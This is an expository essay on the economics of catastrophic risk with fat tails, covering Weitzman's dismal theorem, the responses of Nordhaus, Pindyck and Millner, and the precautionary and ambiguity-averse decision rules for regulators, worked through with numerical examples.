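With a floor the price is finite, but by the theorem it grows without limit as $\lambda$ grows, for any fixed $n$ and $k$. How much this matters depends on the amount of data. The table gives the price for a simple case with $\eta = 2$, $k = 1$, no discounting, and $Y$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

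| What the analyst knows about the scale | Price with a floor at 1% | Price with a floor at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| An estimate from 100 observations | about 8 | about 8 |
| An estimate from 10 observations | about 22 | about 70 |

An analyst with a hundred observations can ignore where the floor lies. With ten observations, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% triples the price, and lowering it further would raise the price more. Weitzman thought nobody could know $\lambda$ for a climate catastrophe to better than about a factor of ten.

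He gave one example of what is at stake. If $\lambda$ is 1,000, $\eta$ is 2 and a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of about 0.005, society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid it. Under his formulas, the utility of consuming $C$ is $1/D - 1/C$, or $1{,}001 - 1/C$. Present consumption therefore has a utility of 1,000, and a 0.5% chance of losing everything reduces the expected figure to 995. A certain consumption of one-sixth also has a utility of 995, so people would accept losing five-sixths of what they have. For any probability $q$, the share they would give up is

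$$\frac{q\lambda}{1 + q\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ at 100, the answer drops to 33%, and at 10,000 it rises to 98%. The example contains no fat tail or unknown distribution, and the high figure comes entirely from $\lambda$.

Weitzman expected critics to dismiss the theorem because of its infinity, and replied in advance that the infinity is easy to remove. An analyst can cap the losses, cut off the distribution or choose a different starting weight for large scales. The answer is then finite but can still be very large, and it depends on a cap or cutoff that nobody knows how to choose.

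### The claim about the burden

Weitzman compared his theorem to other general results in economics, such as the proposition that free trade is efficient. Anyone who sets such a result aside in a particular case usually has to explain why. He wrote that the burden of proof in climate economics likewise lies "presumptively upon whoever calculates expected discounted utilities" while ignoring that not knowing the probability distribution may affect the answer more than the discount rate or ordinary risk does. Such an analyst should be prepared to explain why the fat tail plays no significant role, even when the analysis treats high temperatures as very harmful.

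This claim places a burden on modellers and does not mention emitters or governments. It is only a presumption, which evidence can rebut. Weitzman left the standard of proof open, since being "prepared to explain" could mean anything from writing a plausible paragraph to giving a demonstration.

Weitzman proposed using a "rule of reason" to decide how much the theorem matters in a given case, based on what people know about $\lambda$, what prior knowledge $k$ they have and how much evidence $n$ they have gathered. The theorem does not apply to a risk that threatens only a small part of society's assets, because the losses have a natural limit. He warned against abandoning cost-benefit analysis out of awe at the theorem, and equally against treating $\lambda$ as one more parameter to estimate and plug in.

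Weitzman also listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems" as potential catastrophes comparable to climate change. He compared two of them with climate change by their total knowledge, $n + k$. Genetically modified crops have a high $k$, he argued, because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, so it is implausible that plants bred for human purposes would overrun wild ones. Asteroids have a high $n$, and he put the chance of a climate cataclysm over two centuries at roughly 10,000 times that of a very large impact. Climate change worried him most because it has little of either kind of knowledge. He admitted that this ranking might be little more than raw intuition, and he did not include runaway computer systems in it. A hazard with no track record has a low $n$, so its rank would depend on whether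 theory limits how bad it could be.

The ranking shows a weakness in the rule. In the theorem, $n$ and $k$ are exact numbers, but nobody can say how many observations climate science amounts to, so two people who disagree about whether the burden applies can each defend a count that supports their view.

### Moving the cutoff outward

Nordhaus proposed a test that does not require counting observations. The analyst calculates the best policy with the tail cut off at some probability, then moves the cutoff outward and checks whether the policy changes. His example is a rule about how far buildings must stand from an earthquake fault. Planning for earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance might give a distance of 100 metres. The analyst then repeats the calculation with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on.

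If the distance barely changes, the problem has what Nordhaus called tail irrelevance. If it changes a lot but eventually settles, the tail has weak dominance. Under strong tail dominance, it never settles and might go from 200 metres to 400 and then to 1,000, so no best policy exists. The dismal theorem describes this case.

The industrial plants with a tail exponent of 1.1 are an example of weak dominance. Moving the cutoff from the worst 1 in 1,000 years to the worst 1 in 1 million raises the average loss from $5.1 million to $7.9 million, below the safeguard's $8 million cost. The safeguard becomes worth buying once the cutoff passes about 1 in 1.6 million, and it stays worth buying because including more of the tail can only raise the average. An analyst who tried only the first two cutoffs would have wrongly rejected the safeguard with some confidence, since the average loss was below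 its cost at both.

A decision-maker can sometimes reach an answer even when the expected loss is infinite. With a tail exponent of 1, for example, the expected loss would keep growing without limit as the cutoff included rarer outcomes, but the decision would stop changing at a cutoff of about 1 in 3,000.

Nordhaus also worked out when the value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite in a simpler model. He supposed that the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to $c^k$. His $k$ describes how quickly very low consumption becomes unlikely, and has nothing to do with Weitzman's measure of prior knowledge. Multiplying the density by the value of an extra unit gives $c^{k-\eta}$, and the total is finite only if

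$$\eta < k + 1$$

The total is finite with $\eta = 2.5$ and $k = 2$ but infinite with $\eta = 3.5$ and $k = 1$. In this model, an infinite total requires both a fat tail and people who are sufficiently averse to risk. In Weitzman's model, the total is infinite at any positive $\eta$ because he applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption, which makes very low consumption far more likely. Nordhaus saw no particular reason to accept that choice.

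Nordhaus then looked for a tail that fat in economic history. He examined declines in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1.1% of cases. The tail exponent was 4.22 for declines of at least 15% and 2.36 (standard error 0.75) for declines of more than 70%. He reasoned that with an exponent of 3, the total would be infinite only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which he thought unrealistically high.

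His margin is smaller than that. He estimated the exponent from the cumulative distribution, where it equals $k+1$, so the threshold for risk aversion is the exponent itself, whether that is 3 or 2.36. Pindyck gives a range of 1.5 to 4 for risk aversion in macroeconomics and finance, so these data do not exclude an infinite result. The data also describe single countries, which could often draw on trade and aid from the rest of the world.

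Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" of strong tail dominance, although analysts should keep watching for one. His only comment on the burden of proof was that Weitzman's broad claim needed qualification. But his conclusion implies a burden too, since analysts would need evidence of strong dominance before setting aside the standard analysis. The example of the industrial plants shows that this requirement is too strict, because weak dominance is enough to reverse a decision.

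### A theorem without a policy

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include any policy. It concerns how bad the future might be, while a cost-benefit analysis concerns how much a policy would improve it. For example, catastrophic asteroids that nothing could stop should have no effect on spending, however much they add to expected losses.

Other critics noticed that the theorem concerns the value of one small extra unit of consumption, not the total that people should pay. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people in the future will have nothing and a 99% chance that they will be as well off as people today. The first small unit stored for them is infinitely valuable, because it might be all they have. But with $\eta = 2$ and no discounting, people today should store only about 13% of their consumption. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*,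 traces this criticism to the economists John Horowitz, Andreas Lange and Larry Karp. He doesn't think it disposes of the theorem, because the criticism assumes that people can deliver consumption to the future with certainty, while cutting emissions only makes extreme warming less likely.

Millner therefore put a policy into the model. In his version, abatement changes the tail exponent $a$ of future warming, and the consumption that remains at high temperatures falls in proportion to $T^{-\gamma}$. Expected utility is finite only if

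$$a > \gamma(\eta - 1)$$

If the condition holds under every policy, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. If it holds only above some level of abatement, the best policy must reach at least that level. If no policy can satisfy it, expected losses are always infinite, and the only candidate for a best policy is to spend everything on abatement.

With the standard quadratic damage function ($\gamma = 2$) and a simple model of climate feedbacks, which gives $a = 1$, the condition requires $\eta$ to be below 1.5. With the steeper damage function that Weitzman preferred ($\gamma \approx 6.7$), $\eta$ must be below 1.15. Both limits are at or below the bottom of the usual range for risk aversion, so other assumptions can fill the gap that Nordhaus identified in the original theorem.

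Physics might still rule out such a tail. Nordhaus used evidence from ancient climates to put an upper limit of about 12°C on the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Millner added that a more sensitive climate takes longer to warm. In a simple model that includes this delay, warming by any given date has an upper limit, even if eventual warming does not. But he did not think a limit on temperature would protect the standard analysis, because consumption might reach zero at a temperature below that limit. Common damage formulas never allow this, and he observed that they leave people with something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If zero consumption has any chance of occurring and $\eta$ is 1 or more, expected utility is minus infinity even without a fat tail.

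Millner also questioned the Bayesian part of the argument. Weitzman's starting weights are one way to represent ignorance about the scale of harm. Another well-known method uses weights that fall exponentially, which Millner expected to produce a thin tail. In the bell-curve example, however, the average price over all scales would still be infinite, because the price at a given scale $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\eta^2 s^2/2)$, which grows faster than any exponential weight declines. Only weights that fall fast enough to offset this growth, or an upper limit on $s$, would make the average finite, and an analyst would have to know something about the risk to justify either.

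### How bad is the worst case?

The most successful objection concerns utility. Pindyck argued that the theorem depends on both the fat tail of the probability distribution and the value that economists assign to an extra unit of consumption as consumption approaches zero. He accepted that this value would be very large, perhaps a large multiple of the value of a statistical life, but saw no sense in calling it infinite. If the value is capped, the expected benefit of preventing warming is finite even when temperatures have a fat tail. His calculations, in which a thin tail could justify more spending than a fat one, relied on such a cap.

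Pindyck wrote that governments should act quickly if warming of more than 10°C has a significant probability and would be catastrophic, and that no theorem about tails is needed to justify this. He did not conclude that climate policy should be weak, but he pointed out that it competes for money with efforts to avoid other catastrophes. Suppose society faces twelve catastrophes and would pay 10% of its output to avoid each one if it were the only threat. Paying to avoid all twelve would take 120% of output. It therefore makes sense to spend less on each than an analysis of one catastrophe at a time would suggest.

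Weitzman answered a cruder version of this point when he wrote that climate change should not be exempt just because his theorem might apply to several risks. That is a fair reply about the burden of explanation, because a dozen analysts can each explain what happens in the tail of their own risk. It does not answer Pindyck's point about the budget, which could not cover every catastrophe if each one created a presumption in favour of spending.

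Millner agreed with Pindyck that the theorem's weak point is its utility function, and considered a smoother alternative to a cap. He divided consumption by $\eta$ and added a positive constant $\nu$, which makes utility finite at zero consumption. In a test with a very fat tail and $\eta = 4$, the value of a guaranteed future unit of consumption changed by a factor of about 100 million as $\nu$ rose from 0.001 to 1, but changed little as $\nu$ rose further. Millner therefore suggested that $\nu$ above 1 might suit the analysis of catastrophes.

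At $\nu = 1$, his formula gives relative risk aversion of only 0.8 at today's level of consumption, well below the range that Pindyck cites. The analysis is insensitive to the tail partly because it assumes that people care much less about risk in general. A smaller $\nu$ avoids this but makes the result depend heavily on the exact value of $\nu$, which is the difficulty that Weitzman described.

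Millner also relied on a result by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky. When utility has a lower limit, the ranking of any two policies is unaffected by events of sufficiently small probability. He concluded that the dismal theorem is therefore not a problem for policy choice. But the result doesn't specify which probabilities are small enough, and that depends on how low the limit is. Utility is bounded in Weitzman's 83% example, and an event with a probability of 0.005 still determines the outcome of the analysis. With the same $\lambda$ of 1,000, eliminating even a 1 in 10,000 chance would be worth 9% of consumption.

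Even if nobody regards any outcome as infinitely bad, social welfare can fall to minus infinity while consumption is still above zero. Millner showed this by adding up utilities in a population where some people are much more averse to risk than others, so that a tiny, extremely cautious minority dominated the total. He also noted that the usual models hold the population fixed while consumption collapses, although a real catastrophe on that scale would kill people. An analyst then has to decide how to count lives that end or never begin. A modeller who reports a finite result has already made these judgements, which cannot be derived from expected-value analysis.

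### Weitzman's reply

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) answered his critics by relying less on the theorem. He wrote that he was far more committed to the underlying ideas than to the mathematical form he had given them. He now objected that standard climate analyses hardly change when the treatment of disasters changes, which he found peculiar given how little anyone knows. For 800,000 years before the industrial era, carbon dioxide had stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million. It had passed 390 when he wrote, and typical analyses recommended letting it approach 700. He claimed only that these analyses might not be robust, not that they were wrong.

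Weitzman also restated his condition as a fat tail in the total loss of welfare, which combines the probability of high temperatures with the damage they do, people's aversion to risk and the discount rate. A fat tail in temperature alone is not enough, because with a mild enough damage function, extreme warming hardly affects the result, whatever its probability. This concedes a good deal to Nordhaus and Pindyck, since whether the tail of welfare losses is fat then depends on the case.

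The reply also connects policy to the tail, which the theorem did not. Weitzman calculated the chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C if greenhouse gases stabilized at different concentrations. With a Pareto tail, the chance is 3.2% at 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent and 0.83% at 500. With a bell curve, it is 0.1% at 700 and about 1 in 10 billion at 500. Under either assumption, stabilizing at 500 instead of 700 removes most of the extreme risk, but the chance falls by more than 2 percentage points with the Pareto tail and by only about a tenth of a point with the bell curve. An analyst who uses the bell curve without comment has therefore already made a large part of the policy decision.

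### Averaging rival models

Instead of choosing between the two curves, an analyst could weight and average them, but the fatter tail would have a disproportionate effect on the result. Suppose an analyst of the industrial plants gives 95% weight to a tail exponent of 3 and 5% to an exponent of 1.1, with a smallest loss of $1 million in both models. The fat-tailed model supplies 28% of the expected loss despite its 5% weight. It also supplies 99.7% of the chance of a year worse than $100 million, and its share approaches 100% for larger losses. If the analyst gave even 1% weight to a model with an exponent of 1 or less, the combined expected loss would be infinite.

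Weitzman's theorem works the same way, since a Student-t distribution is an average of bell curves in which the widest ones determine the tail. This supports his claim about the burden, because an analyst can't justify leaving out a fat tail just by showing that a thin one is more likely. The analyst must show that the fat-tailed model deserves almost no weight, or that including it wouldn't change the decision.

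Records often cannot show this. Suppose two models of the plants make the same predictions for ordinary years, but the first includes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic year and the second includes none. If we initially gave the first model a 5% probability of being right, fifty years without a catastrophe would lower that only to about 4.8%.

Averaging can also mislead. Nordhaus criticised Weitzman for averaging the 95th percentiles of 22 studies of climate sensitivity. One study had reported an infinite 95th percentile, and including it as reported would have made the average infinite too. If one study has ten measurements of a quantity and another has 10,000 independent ones, pooling the measurements gives a result almost exactly as precise as the larger study's, while averaging the two margins of error gives a figure more than fifteen times too wide. Independent evidence about the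 same quantity should narrow the distribution. The fattest tail can legitimately dominate only when the evidence is insufficient to choose between the models.

A rule that always followed the model with the fattest tail would also be easy to exploit. Anyone who wanted to block an activity could propose a model with infinite average damages and ask for it to get 1% of the weight. Whoever proposes such a model should have to give some reason to take it seriously, such as a physical mechanism or a record of similar losses.

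### What remains of the burden claim

The dismal theorem would show that society should pay almost anything to avoid a catastrophe only if the losses were infinitely bad, and Pindyck and Millner give good reasons to reject that assumption. The theorem also does not show that whoever wants to continue a risky activity must first prove it safe. That is a separate claim about policy, which Weitzman did not make.

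A narrower claim about estimates still holds. Anyone who asks others to rely on an expected value should have to show that the decision it supports doesn't change when the cutoff moves outward, or when the model uses other plausible tails and values for the worst outcome. This requirement doesn't depend on an infinite expectation or on proof that the tail is fat. Weak tail dominance is enough to justify the requirement because it can reverse a decision. Weitzman asked for something close to this in 2011, and Nordhaus's test is a practical way to meet the requirement.

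An analyst can meet this burden with strong evidence that the total loss is limited, or that the policy would not affect the extreme outcomes. In other cases, the analyst can show that the estimate barely changes as the cutoff moves further out, as happens for the plants once the cutoff is remote enough. Anyone who relies on the tail to justify a restriction bears the same burden. A regulator who rejects the owners' $5.1 million estimate in favour of $11 million has to defend the exponent of 1.1, and an economist who recommends giving up 83% of consumption has to defend a $\lambda$ of 1,000.

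Sometimes neither side can prove its case. The owners of a plant might be unable to show that the tail is harmless, and the regulator unable to show that it justifies the cost of a safeguard. The expected value then gives them no basis for a decision, and they need some other rule.

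## Decision rules when the worst case has no known bound

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow a project worth $100 million. The developer's analyst puts the expected loss at $40 million, but has left out one kind of accident, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows how much damage it would do. Experts will say only that the loss would be between $100 billion and $100 trillion. The upper figure is close to what the world produces in a year.

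If $L$ is the loss from the accident, the project's net value is

$$100 - 40 - \frac{L}{10{,}000} = 60 - \frac{L}{10{,}000}$$

The project's expected net benefit is +50 for the smallest loss and −9,940 for the largest. It is zero when the loss is 600,000, so the regulator only needs to know whether the loss would be above or below that figure. If the evidence can't settle this, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. The regulator will refuse the project if the developer must show that the loss would be below 600,000, but will allow it if opponents must show that the loss would be higher.

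Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of break-even analysis when officials know the range of an outcome but not the probabilities within it. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The method doesn't settle the project's case because the project's range includes the break-even point, so the regulator needs another decision rule.

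### Expected value with the tail included

The regulator could keep using expected value by choosing a probability distribution for the loss. The principle of insufficient reason is an old proposal to treat all possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. If every loss in the range is equally likely, the average is about 50 million and the project's net value is −4,945. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the average is about 14.5 million and the net value is −1,386. The principle gives no reason to prefer either version, and Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary.

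The project should be rejected under both versions, but not under other reasonable distributions. With a Pareto tail that starts at 100,000 and has an exponent of 3, the average loss is about 150,000 and the project's net value is 45. With an exponent of 1.1 and a limit of 100 million, the average loss is about 549,000 and the net value is 5. Raising the limit to 300 million makes the net value slightly negative, so the decision depends on a limit that nobody can observe.

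### Expected shortfall

Bank regulators faced a similar difficulty with value-at-risk, the loss that a bank has only a stated chance, such as 1%, of exceeding. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, decided to replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall for trading losses. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, where the worst cases are a stated percentage of all cases.

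The project's value-at-risk at 1% hardly changes when the analyst adds the accident, because the accident has a probability of only 0.01%. The figure is the same whether the accident would cost 100,000 or 100 million. Expected shortfall does depend on the size of the loss. The accident makes up a hundredth of the worst 1% of cases, so it adds a hundredth of its loss to their average, which is 1,000 in the first case and 1 million in the second.

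To use expected shortfall, the regulator must also set a limit on it. If that limit allows the accident to add no more than 6,000, the developer must show that the loss would be below 600,000, which is what was originally in dispute. Unless the regulator also adjusts the limit for benefits, a project worth 100 and a project worth a million could fail the same test.

If the tail is so fat that its exponent is 1 or below, expected shortfall is infinite, like the ordinary average, and no project with such a tail can meet a finite limit on it. Value-at-risk remains finite only because it is a percentile and ignores the size of the losses beyond it.

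### Maximin

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of about 100 million if the regulator allows the project and zero if it refuses, so maximin favours refusal. The rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody can supply them. But maximin would still favour refusal if the accident had a probability of 1 in 10 billion, or if the project were worth a million. Applied literally, it would rule out almost any project that might lose money.

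Its defenders therefore limit where it applies. The philosopher John Rawls thought it suited people who cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little for gains above what the cautious choice guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle for regulation on these conditions, adding that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein quotes his example, in which option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, an extra $50 is a poor reason to choose A.

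The project only partly meets Gardiner's conditions. The regulator knows the probability of the accident, but not the probabilities of the different losses it might cause. How much the gains matter depends on the alternatives. Refusing the project gives up 60 if no substitute exists, but only 5 if a safer technology would provide the same service for a net value of 55.

Gardiner thought climate change met his conditions for using maximin, partly because the world could afford to stabilise emissions. Sunstein disagrees, since following maximin strictly would probably raise energy prices sharply and increase poverty, and no government could treat those losses as small. He also notes that the rule risks being trivial if its conditions hold completely, because anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. The rule matters most when caution is expensive, but Gardiner's conditions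 give it less support in those cases.

Many economists object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein answers that the objection assumes people have probabilities in mind. Under Knightian uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known but nobody can assign probabilities to them, so a person's choice of the safer option can't be used to infer how much risk they would accept at known odds. He concedes that the objection has force when officials know a probability lies in a low range. It therefore applies to the project's accident, since the regulator knows its probability is 1 in 10,000.

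In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein concludes that the maximin rule is generally bad for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. He lists fat tails among the conditions that can make the rule attractive, but warns that the case is harder when removing a danger is very costly or means giving up very large gains. In 2024 he proposed asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Maximin would require banning it, but a country that can easily absorb a $10 million loss should probably allow it.

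By this test, the regulator has a good case for refusing the project, because 60 is small compared with a possible loss of 100 million. But the answer changes if the regulator faces 10,000 similar projects. Refusing them all would cost 600,000 and prevent one accident on average, so the policy is worthwhile only if an accident costs more than 600,000. The loss from refusing can be small for one project but large for a general rule, so a regulator who uses Sunstein's test has to decide which to count.

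### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argued for reversing the burden of proof, but only for risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm to a whole system, such as human extinction. They would require anyone who proposes an action that might cause ruin to show with near-certainty that the action is safe. They leave local harm, even if severe, to ordinary risk management.

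They argue that someone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and survives has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 independent exposures, the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 46,000 it is 99%. Because they measure harm by how long it lasts, they count permanent ruin as infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. Evidence that accepting the risk was a mistake would arrive only after the ruin, too late to correct it. They add that doubts about a model call for more caution, since a less reliable model leaves a wider range of possible outcomes.

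A regulator can apply the argument just by judging whether harm could spread through the whole system, without knowing the probability of ruin. Taleb and colleagues think scientists can often make this judgement by studying how the system is connected. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis is appropriate for small-scale nuclear power, because the harm from an accident would stay local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because the crops can spread uncontrollably and farmers plant them over vast areas.

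The decision rule for the project depends on whether the accident could cause ruin. The world could probably recover from losing a year's output, so cost-benefit analysis would apply to a loss of that size. If the accident could cause extinction, the developer would have to rule that out almost completely, and showing that the loss would probably be below 600,000 would not be enough.

The argument from repetition shows that a society can't keep taking the same risk of ruin indefinitely. It doesn't justify the conclusion of Taleb and colleagues that any genuine risk of ruin should be treated as if ruin were inevitable. If a society began with a risk of 1 in 10,000 and halved it every time it acted, the total chance of ruin would stay below 1 in 5,000, however often it acted. The argument from infinite harm gives no way to rank the options if refusing a project also carries some chance of ruin,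 because both then have an infinite expected loss.

Taleb and colleagues address a version of this problem in discussing the claim that genetically modified crops could prevent famine. They call the claim a red herring because hunger comes from bad economic and agricultural policies that governments could change. More generally, they prefer removing the source of a danger to adding new technology to control it, because the technology may create risks of its own. Their answer depends on whether safer remedies exist and would work, and establishing that takes evidence about each case.

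Scientists and economists can also disagree about which risks belong in this class. Weitzman found evolution's long record reassuring about genetically modified crops, but Taleb and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, arguing that natural selection tests each change slowly and locally, whereas a company can spread an engineered variety across the world before anyone discovers a problem. Sunstein wrote in 2024 that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples for maximin. A few decades without disaster would not persuade Taleb and colleagues, who say a change to a whole system needs a very long safe history before its record provides much evidence of safety.

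If only a very long history could meet the burden, their rule would ban any new technology that might cause ruin. But they also let a developer meet it by building barriers that keep harm local or by rigorously analysing the global harm in advance. Barriers will usually be more practical, because showing that harm cannot spread past a certain point doesn't require predicting everything that might go wrong before it.

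### Rules for unknown probabilities

Other rules use the probabilities people have while allowing for those they lack. *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2014) reviews several. Most draw on ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. For example, many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on a coin with an unknown bias, even if they have no reason to think either side of it is more likely.

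In the simplest of these rules, maxmin expected utility, the regulator lists every probability distribution consistent with the evidence and judges each option by its lowest expected value. The project's lowest expected value is −9,940, so the regulator refuses it. Unlike maximin, this rule accounts for the accident's low probability, so the regulator would allow the project if it were worth more than 10,040.

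Minimax regret compares each choice with what would have been best. If the regulator allows the project and the accident would cost 100 million, the expected value is 9,940 lower than if it had refused. If the regulator refuses and the accident would cost only 100,000, it loses the project's value of 50. Refusing therefore has the smaller maximum regret. Once the project is worth more than 5,045, allowing it has the smaller maximum regret.

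The table gives the smallest benefit at which each rule would allow the project, keeping its risks the same.

| Rule | Smallest benefit |
|---|---|
| Expected value without the accident | 40 |
| Expected value, every order of magnitude equally likely | 1,486 |
| Expected value, every loss equally likely | 5,045 |
| Minmax regret | 5,045 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 10,040 |
| Maximin | about 100 million |

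The smooth ambiguity model lets the regulator treat some distributions as more plausible than others. Suppose there are only two candidates, one in which the accident costs 100,000 and one in which it costs 100 million. A regulator who simply averaged them would allow the project if the second had a weight below 0.5%. An ambiguity-averse regulator first converts each expected value $v$ into a score, such as

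$$\phi(v) = -e^{-v/k}$$

and then averages the scores. A smaller $k$ means stronger aversion. With $k$ at 10,000, the regulator allows the project only if the large loss has a weight below 0.29%. With $k$ at 1,000, the weight must be below about 1 in 425,000. The model therefore needs two subjective inputs, the weights and $k$, and the decision can depend heavily on both.

Economists also use multiplier preferences. The analyst starts from a best-guess distribution and considers worse ones, with a penalty that grows with their distance from the best guess. Heal and Millner think this suits analysts who trust one model and doubt only its details, which is not the situation in climate economics. Fat tails are also a problem, because with the usual penalty the rule is equivalent to averaging an exponential function of the loss. Under Weitzman's broad definition of a fat tail, that average can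 be infinite even when the expected loss is finite.

Heal and Millner report from their work with Dietz that ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the best level of emissions cuts. But in their simulations with the DICE model, it increased the benefits of cutting emissions, sometimes dramatically. They think reasonable people can disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational.

The results of all these rules depend on which distributions the regulator includes. If an opponent of the project adds a model in which the accident costs 1 billion, maxmin expected utility requires a benefit of 100,040 instead of 10,040. As with averaging, whoever proposes such a model should have to defend it before the regulator includes it.

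### Thresholds and proportional precaution

Many precautionary principles are weaker than maximin. One often-quoted version, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, comes from the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration doesn't specify who must prove what. Refusing the project is cost-effective only if the loss would exceed 600,000, and whether it would is in dispute.

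The philosopher Henry Shue argues that governments should act promptly, even without a numerical probability, when the possible losses are massive, the mechanism is well understood, the conditions for it are accumulating, and prevention would not cost too much. A melting ice sheet can meet this test even if nobody can give the probability of its collapse. The project's accident would meet it if engineers understood how it could happen and saw its causes building up.

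Under Shue's test, a bare possibility of harm is not enough to block an action. But a new technology might fail in a way nobody understands yet, and that danger would not qualify either, however large the possible loss. The test works better as a sufficient reason to take precautions than as a requirement that opponents must meet before a regulator can act.

The philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be proportional. The version of the precautionary principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it, and among the precautions that pass this test, the regulator should prefer the least costly. If a safeguard costs 15 and makes the project's accident 1,000 times less likely, the project is worth between 35 and 45 across the whole range of losses. Allowing it with the safeguard is therefore better than refusing it, whether or not the loss exceeds 600,000. The developer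 would have to prove that the safeguard works, which may be easier than finding a limit on the damage. Strict maximin would still forbid the project, because the worst outcome remains possible.

Waiting for more evidence is sometimes better than either allowing or refusing a project. If the regulator would otherwise refuse, a study that costs 5 and could determine the size of the loss is worthwhile when it has more than a 10% chance of finding that the loss is only 100,000. Sunstein points out that delay can also do harm, which officials often can't calculate for the same reason they wanted to wait. Waiting to approve a new project may do little harm, but many people can die if officials wait to respond to a pandemic.

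### Precaution can also cause a catastrophe

The worst outcome of refusing the project is zero only if nothing terrible can happen without it. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues that the precautionary principle's most serious problem is that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Phillips-Robins gives the example of research on new pathogens, which might start a pandemic or provide the means to stop one. He also describes a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Under maximin, officials would reject the drug if they looked only at the harm it might cause.

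Suppose the project in the example also reduced the chance of a separate disaster, one that would cost 100 million, by 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit of 10,000 would justify the project even if its own accident would cost 100 million. Sunstein draws attention to such "miracles", very large benefits with small or unknown probabilities. A developer could exploit this reasoning by inventing an enormous benefit to offset an enormous risk.

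Taleb and colleagues have a partial answer to the charge of paralysis. They say that crossing the road is risky for one person but can't cause human extinction, so their principle doesn't forbid it. Most innovation can therefore continue, as long as mistakes stay local. Steel answers with a consistency requirement, which rules out a precaution if the same standard of evidence shows that it could itself cause a catastrophe. Neither answer helps much when both options carry a credible risk of global disaster, and the regulator then has to compare probabilities, however rough.

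### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Expected value has a related problem, which Phillips-Robins calls fanaticism. A very small probability of a very large harm can determine every choice. He cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that figure, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction is enough to cancel the project's net value of 60. Posner's example was a particle accelerator that some scientists had suggested might create a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. If a mere suggestion of extinction counts for enough, anyone can stop any activity by suggesting that it might cause extinction. Philosophers call this kind of manipulation Pascal's mugging.

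This reasoning is hard to reject without giving up something else that seems obvious. A 99.999% chance of saving a million people is better than a certainty of saving one. Reducing the chance again by the same proportion to save vastly more people also seems better, and so on. After a million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 20,000, although every step looked like an improvement. Someone who rejects the final gamble must say that at some step, a tiny reduction in the chance of success outweighed any increase in the number of lives saved.

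Phillips-Robins replies with a Bayesian argument that analysts have a general idea of what policies achieve, so they should give less weight to an estimate that is both extreme and unreliable. In some models, the expected effect of a policy even falls as the claimed effect rises, because the claim's credibility falls faster than its size grows. For example, if a claim of ten times as much harm is one-twentieth as credible, it adds half as much to the expected loss.

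This reply works against invented threats, but it doesn't settle disputes about real fat tails. If a tenfold larger harm is only five times less credible, it adds twice as much to the expected loss. Credibility falls faster than harm grows only when the tail exponent is above 1. A regulator can dismiss a threat that someone makes up on the spot, but needs evidence to dismiss a 1-in-10,000 accident that engineers have described.

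A high enough probability threshold would exclude both kinds of claim. A regulator who ignored probabilities below 1 in 5,000 would disregard the accident and allow the project. With a threshold of 1 in 20,000, the accident would count and the dispute would continue. Phillips-Robins argues that officials need numbers to set such a threshold sensibly, because a 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable while a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping might not be. Once they have the numbers, they may as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis. For the project, the right threshold would be about 1 in 1,700 if the loss were 100,000 and 1 in 1.7 million if it were 100 million.

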